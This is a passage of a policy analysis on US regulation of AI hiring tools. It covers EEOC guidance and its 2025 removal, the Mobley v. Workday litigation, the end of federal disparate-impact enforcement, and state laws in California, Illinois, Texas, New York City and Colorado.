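### What the agencies did

By the time of the letter, federal agencies had acted on some of these subjects.

| Request | What had happened by January 2024 | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on Title VII | The EEOC published its May 2023 document | The document excluded validity, CDT's main concern |
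| Guidance on age discrimination | The EEOC settled a lawsuit against iTutorGroup | The coalition asked for guidance again |
| Enforcement against discriminatory technology | The EEOC made it a priority in its final plan of September 2023 | The plan stated priorities but set no standards for tools |
| More information about employers' tools | The Labor Department began asking federal contractors about them in audits | Other employers did not have to answer |
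| Guidance on monitoring software | No EEOC guidance | The coalition asked again |

There is little evidence that CDT caused any of this. The final enforcement plan mentioned targeted job advertisements, for instance, but so did the draft CDT commented on. The EEOC had been running its own AI initiative since 2021. The audit question came from the Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs. Its director had received the 2021 coalition letter, which urged agencies to be "proactive and creative" in collecting data, but this shows only that the office knew about the request.

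The iTutorGroup case was the EEOC's first over an automated hiring tool, according to the ACLU letter. The agency alleged that the company's software rejected women over 55 and men over 60, and in September 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000. The case showed that the EEOC would sue over software, but it did not test Scherer's theory, because an explicit age cutoff is intentional discrimination and no one had to argue about correlation or validity.

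### Objections from commissioners and business

Sonderling and Commissioner Andrea Lucas complained at the 2023 hearing that the people who make these tools were missing. Sonderling said that none of the 12 witnesses had ever designed, sold, bought or implemented one, and that only two represented employer organizations. One business witness was Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, who managed a privacy working group of nearly 300 companies and trade associations. JD Supra described the panelists as professors, nonprofit representatives, attorneys and a workforce consultant.

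Sonderling argued that the Commission was hearing accusations with no rebuttal, even though AI could also reduce discrimination and make workplaces more accessible. He said any further action on AI needed a robust public comment period, which the 2022 document lacked.

The complaint was fair. When Lucas asked how often application forms use drop-down menus that exclude older people, neither Ajunwa nor Heather Tinsley-Fix of AARP, which represents older Americans, could say. A vendor might have known, and could also have challenged Scherer's claim that hiring tools "rarely, if ever" measure job ability directly. Burrows kept the record open for 15 days for written comments, but these could not replace questioning a developer in public.

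Lucas also doubted that the agency needed many new rules. She pointed out that the Uniform Guidelines already covered all selection procedures, according to questions and answers the agencies published in 1979. She suggested that the EEOC might need to do a better job of telling people this, and Ajunwa agreed that education was necessary. Lucas's point answers whether the law covers software, but not Scherer's question about what evidence an employer needs to defend it.

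Employers, like civil rights groups, wanted more detailed federal standards, but they hoped to gain legal protection by meeting them, while CDT mainly wanted grounds to hold companies liable. Sonderling said vendors had asked why the EEOC or the Labor Department could not certify their products, as the Agriculture Department certifies organic food. He also raised earlier testimony about a safe harbor, which would give employers some protection while they tested tools. Ajunwa favored a safe harbor for companies that volunteered for outside audits.

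The Commission's membership made a formal compromise difficult. It had four members at the time of the hearing, so Burrows and Samuels would have needed Sonderling's or Lucas's vote for a majority. Burrows instead issued the May 2023 document as technical assistance, which avoided a deadlock but left Sonderling's demand unmet. The document also lacked the added weight that the coalition later sought.

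### Vendor liability and *Mobley v. Workday*

The EEOC had told employers that they could be liable for a vendor's tool. The coalition wanted the agency to explain when the vendor itself could be liable. It argued that small employers often cannot check a vendor's claims, and that pursuing one vendor is more efficient than pursuing each of its customers. The groups asked about three legal theories:

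- The vendor is an employment agency, which Title VII defines as a person who regularly procures workers for employers or jobs for workers.
- The vendor is an indirect employer, because it interferes with an applicant's relationship with the company that is hiring.
- The vendor is the employer's agent, because the employer has delegated part of the hiring process to it.

In 2023 a federal court in Florida dismissed a suit against LinkedIn because the plaintiff had not alleged enough facts to show that the company was an employment agency. On January 19, 2024, six days before the coalition's letter, a court in California dismissed *Mobley v. Workday* on similar grounds, but allowed the plaintiff to amend the complaint.

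The employers' law firm Fisher Phillips describes Derek Mobley as a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression. He alleges that screening software from Workday, a human resources software company, discriminated against him when he applied for jobs at other companies. After Mobley amended his complaint, the EEOC filed a friend-of-the-court brief in April 2024 arguing that he had plausibly alleged all three theories.

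Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed that July. She rejected the employment-agency theory but found it plausible that Workday was an agent, because its customers had allegedly delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The law firm Akin Gump noted that the ruling relied heavily on how automated the software was and how much decision-making authority it had. A vendor whose product only organizes applications would therefore have a better defense. Dorrian reported in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* that Lin also dismissed the intentional discrimination claims, leaving mostly disparate impact claims.

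On May 16, 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action on the age claim, which allowed other applicants over 40 to join. Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* identifies the common issue as Workday's alleged use of AI recommendations to score, sort, rank or screen them. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explained, the bar is low at this stage, and courts examine the evidence much more closely after discovery.

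In January 2026, Workday argued that the federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, a position that two federal appeals courts have taken, HR Dive reported. On March 6, 2026, the court issued an order on Workday's motion to dismiss parts of the latest complaint. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing wrote in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the order changed little. The age claim was still pending that November.

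In June 2026, Lin ruled that applicants outside California could sue under California law because Workday had allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also let an ADA claim proceed, which alleges that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as employment gaps, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The EEOC had used a similar example in its 2022 document. Workday replied that its technology considers only job qualifications, not protected traits, and makes no hiring decisions. Its point about qualifications and protected traits is a better answer to a charge of intentional bias than to a disparate-impact claim.

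The plaintiffs then sought class status, as Dayton's BIN 1340 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday opposed the request on November 10, 2026, and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarized the two filings. Workday said that the challenged features came from two companies, that each customer chose whether to turn them on, and that recruiters made the decisions. It also said there was no evidence that its AI had scored most of the people in the collective.

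These are serious objections to a single nationwide case, because the plaintiffs may struggle to show one common practice if employers used different features in different ways. The dispute over who was scored also illustrates Scherer's point about records, because an applicant cannot know which features an employer had turned on.

Another of Workday's arguments is less convincing. The company said that plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections, whatever the software did. A useful comparison would need results for all applicants, including those who were hired.

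Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027. The court has not yet decided whether Workday's tools had a disparate impact or, if so, whether they were job-related.

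## The removal of federal guidance in 2025 and whether it mattered

While *Mobley v. Workday* was in its early stages, federal agencies took down most of what they had published about AI in hiring. Scherer said the reversal might worry businesses as much as civil rights advocates. Employers' lawyers correctly pointed out that the discrimination statutes were still in force. But within months the government also began to abandon disparate-impact enforcement, which matters far more for automated hiring tools than the loss of the guidance.

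### How the documents came down

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Three days later, he signed an order titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence." It required agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

The EEOC removed its AI guidance on January 27, according to K&L Gates' *The Changing Landscape of AI* (2025). The removal covered both the 2022 ADA document and the 2023 Title VII document. Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* lists two more removed documents, the tip sheet for workers and a December 2024 fact sheet on wearable devices. The fact sheet warned that tracking an employee's location, heart rate or fatigue could violate the ADA. It had partly met the requests from CDT and its allies for advice on workplace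 monitoring, and it was online for less than two months.

According to TechTarget's *Trump actions could undermine EEOC AI bias efforts*, the EEOC explained the removal by saying that Trump had rescinded Biden's orders on AI, including the 2023 one, and that it wanted its documents to be consistent with the new order. But both main documents were older than the 2023 order, so the EEOC could not have written them to carry it out. The new leadership could still choose to review them, though the required review did not obviously cover them.

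EPI's *Protecting and empowering workers in an age of artificial intelligence* explains that the Labor Department's best-practices guide, by contrast, did come out of Biden's order. The 17-page guide, published in October 2024, advised AI developers and employers to tell workers which tools they were using, audit those tools for biased outcomes, handle employee data responsibly, and assess the effects on people with disabilities. Cullen reported that the department withdrew the guide the week before the EEOC acted. K&L Gates said only that the department had posted a notice that the guide might be outdated, and that the guide was no longer available in some of its former locations.

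The department's contractor office, which oversees equal opportunity at companies with federal contracts, had issued its own AI guidance in April 2024. The office told contractors that their existing obligations applied to AI and that they needed to monitor automated systems for adverse impact. K&L Gates found this guidance still online on January 31, 2025, but Cooley listed it as removed in February.

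### Taking down a page and rescinding a document

When an agency rescinds a document, it announces that the document no longer represents its position, but taking down the page leaves that unclear. An EEOC spokesperson told TechTarget that the agency was reviewing the AI documents, which does not mean it had rejected their interpretation of the law.

The EEOC could not have voted on withdrawing its AI guidance at the time because it lacked a quorum. Trump had fired Burrows and Samuels in late January, and acting chair Andrea Lucas was already reversing the agency's course, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Return Upends EEOC's Enforcement Agenda at Record Speed* (2025) reported. But a chair can approve technical assistance alone, so Lucas probably did not need a vote to withdraw it.

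The commissioners had approved the harassment guidance by vote, so Lucas had to wait for a quorum to rescind it in January 2026. Kotagal then objected in public that the majority was acting "without public input", according to Michigan Public (2026). If the Commission had voted on its AI guidance, as CDT's coalition asked in 2024, the guidance would have been harder to remove, but it might have lasted only another year.

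*The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that both documents and the page for the agency's AI initiative were still missing from the EEOC's website on March 21, 2026. A landing page on AI and the ADA remained, but its links to the guidance were broken. The agency's older, general fact sheet on employment tests was still available. The Justice Department's 2022 companion document was also still online, so the government was publishing advice on AI and disability for state and local employers but had removed the fuller version for private ones.

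### Scherer's response and the employers' lawyers

Scherer, then at CDT, told Cullen for a Law360 article of January 28, 2025 that the rapid change in AI policy was "unprecedented" and that businesses might be as "nervous" about it as civil rights advocates. "Companies aren't used to experiencing whiplash like this between administrations," he said. Speaking as a former lawyer for employers, he said companies consult informal federal advice when they write their policies, particularly on questions the courts have not yet addressed. The use of AI in hiring was one of those questions.

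The same article quoted two lawyers who represent employers. Joseph Lockinger of Cooley said the agencies had mostly told employers that existing laws applied to AI, and that this was still true. David Walton of Fisher Phillips thought employers should develop their own safeguards whatever the agencies did, since "Title VII already prevents the use of biased tools". But Olga Akselrod of the ACLU said removing the guidance would "increase uncertainty and legal risk for employers" and worsen existing harms to workers.

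These views are mostly compatible. An employer's duties can stay the same while its legal risk rises, because it may understand those duties less well. Lockinger also regretted the loss of "multiple years of work" on a framework for employers, a complaint similar to Scherer's.

Walton and Scherer differ on how much the advice affected what employers did. Walton described what employers should do, while Scherer described how they decide what to do. Both can be right, but for different companies. A large employer can pay a law firm to explain how Title VII applies to a resume screener, while a small one that buys the same software is more likely to depend on free government advice. Adam Forman, who advises employers at Epstein Becker Green, made a sensible suggestion for employers who already know about the withdrawn documents, which was to keep using them because they would help with both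 current law and new state laws.

The loss was also uneven. The Title VII document had left out validity, so its withdrawal removed no guidance on Scherer's main question of what evidence an employer needs to defend a tool. The ADA document was more useful because it gave practical examples on accommodation.

### The end of federal disparate-impact enforcement

Lockinger expected the agencies to open fewer AI investigations but thought workers could still sue. The retreat went further in April 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which adopted a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

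Disparate-impact claims have historically been less common than claims of intentional discrimination. But Bradford Kelley, a lawyer at Littler and former chief counsel to Commissioner Sonderling, told Carrier Management (2025) that AI discrimination is more likely to take the form of disparate impact. A resume screener usually has no explicit rule against a group, so a worker who has to prove intent will often have no case.

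The EEOC carried out the order in stages. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), an annual review by the employers' law firm Seyfarth Shaw, describes a memorandum of September 15, 2025, in which the agency told field offices to close every investigation of a disparate-impact charge by the end of the month. Workers whose charges rested only on disparate impact received letters allowing them to sue. The agency also eliminated the jobs of many of its statisticians and labor economists, the staff who would have analyzed a tool's selection rates.

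A former Amazon delivery driver challenged the closures in *Cross v. EEOC*, filed on October 20, 2025, arguing that the law requires the agency to investigate such charges. She had charged that Amazon's delivery quotas effectively denied drivers bathroom breaks, which hurt women more. CDT had made a similar argument to the EEOC in 2023 about software that enforces a fixed pace of work. Seyfarth Shaw thought the suit was unlikely to change the agency's priorities.

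On June 4, 2026, Lucas replaced the EEOC's Strategic Enforcement Plan, which had made discriminatory hiring technology a priority, with the *National Enforcement Plan* (2026). Under the new plan, the agency will not start or continue any lawsuit that advances a disparate-impact claim. The plan never mentions AI. Kotagal denounced it, pointing to the growing use of AI tools with "inherent biases", according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

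The plan's justification is that intentional discrimination is worse and that the agency has limited resources. The agency receives over 80,000 charges a year on average and has to choose among them. But limited resources are a weak reason to ignore hiring software, because one product can screen applicants for hundreds of employers, so a single investigation could affect far more people than most individual charges do.

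The EEOC could still sue over an explicit age cutoff like the one it alleged against iTutorGroup, because that is intentional discrimination. The new plan also lists "mass denials of accommodations" as an example of a priority. The future of claims under the ADA's separate ban on screening out disabled people is less certain, because the plan does not specify whether the agency will treat such screening as a form of disparate impact.

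On July 1, 2026, the EEOC (2026) released a draft strategic plan for its operations through 2030. In it, the agency recognized that generative AI would change how people apply for jobs and how employers screen them, but set no enforcement priority or performance measure on the subject, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC's Draft Strategic Plan for FY 2026-2030 Comment Period Closes July 19* (2026). According to the same article, the EEOC had cautioned employers to audit their AI and warned that using it would not excuse discrimination. The draft did not include detailed advice to replace the guidance the agency had removed. The commissioners adopted the final plan on August 26 by two votes to one, still with no priority or measure on AI, according to Jackson Lewis' *EEOC's Updated Strategic Plan for 2026-2030*.

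### The Justice Department's opinion and the Uniform Guidelines

The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion on disparate impact is the clearest federal rejection of Scherer's legal argument, although it is not about AI. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that an employer needs to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. A tool that picks predictors by correlation alone would almost always pass that test, because an employer could say it chose people who resembled its successful workers.

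Crowell & Moring expected employers to use the opinion's arguments in court. Former EEOC chair Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, rejected the department's claim that disparate-impact law forces employers to favor some groups, pointing out that the law forbids only unjustified disparities. She also described a 2021 case in which the EEOC won relief for women who had lost truck-driving jobs because of a test that the company could not connect to the work, which many of them had already done successfully. Burrows is not a neutral source, since she led the agency when it published the AI documents, but the example shows how a disparate-impact claim can get a bad test removed without proof that anyone meant to discriminate.

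Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC has sent its proposed rescission of the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review. The National Law Review quoted the EEOC's statement that its action "would not impact other agencies' interpretation and application" of the guidelines.

When OPM dropped the guidelines from its rules for federal hiring, it kept the requirement that employment practices be job-related and based on sound job analysis. A federal agency that buys an automated hiring tool therefore still has to make sure the tool is job-related.

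### State laws as a partial substitute

Several states and New York City have their own rules on AI in hiring, but the rules differ on whether discrimination requires intent.

| Place | In force since | What the law prohibits | Other provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | October 1, 2025 | Intentional discrimination and unjustified disparate impact | Employers keep records for four years; vendors can be liable |
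| Illinois | January 1, 2026 | Using AI that has a discriminatory effect | Employers notify workers and may not use ZIP codes |
| Texas | January 1, 2026 | Using AI with intent to discriminate | Only the state attorney general can enforce the law |
| New York City | July 2023 | Using covered tools without a bias audit | Employers notify candidates |

California's regulations come closest to what CDT and its allies wanted from the EEOC. An employer must show that a tool with a disparate impact is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and that no equally effective alternative would discriminate less. A vendor that screens applicants for an employer can count as an employer too. If a tool analyzes facial expressions or tone of voice, the employer may have to offer an accommodation. Cooley adds that an employer's bias testing, including how recent and thorough it was, can be relevant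 to its defense. But the regulations leave Scherer's main question open, because lawyers already dispute what "job-related" means under federal law.

Texas took nearly the opposite approach. Disparate impact alone does not prove a violation of its law, and workers cannot sue under it themselves.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that requires developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Employers must also assess the impact of high-risk systems. The legislature postponed the law from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, partly because of the burden on smaller companies.

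The federal government has also tried to discourage states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill would have denied federal broadband money to states that regulated AI during a moratorium, which EPI said would have lasted ten years. Congress removed the provision before passing the bill. The White House's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, lets agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award funds. This gives states a reason to regulate less but does not cancel any state law.

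### Did employers change what they do?

There is little direct evidence on whether the removals mattered. In 2025, several months after them, the law firm Cooley reported that employers were increasingly mapping where they used AI, recording how it contributed to decisions, and asking vendors about bias testing. Cooley connected this to new state rules and recent lawsuits. One of the lawsuits was a proposed class action against Sirius XM Radio by Arshon Harper, a Black IT professional who says the company rejected 149 of his 150 applications. He alleges that its screening software relied on stand-ins for race such as ZIP codes and schools.

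This supports Walton's view that employers would have reasons to be careful without the federal documents. But it is one law firm's impression, not a survey, and companies that hire lawyers for advice on AI are probably more careful than most. Private lawsuits may also put less pressure on employers than the lawyers suggested. Seyfarth Shaw observed that plaintiffs' lawyers have avoided large hiring cases because they are expensive and the victims are hard to identify. Without the EEOC, plaintiffs' lawyers would have to pay for the investigation and statistical analysis themselves.

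The best evidence on compliance comes from New York City and is discouraging. The National Law Review summarized a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller, who found that the city had received only two complaints about AI hiring tools in two years. The comptroller's staff checked 32 employers' websites and identified at least 17 possible violations that the city had missed. The sample was small, and the violations were unproven. But if employers often neglect a binding law that the city rarely enforces, the EEOC's withdrawal from enforcement has probably weakened compliance more than the removal of its guidance has.
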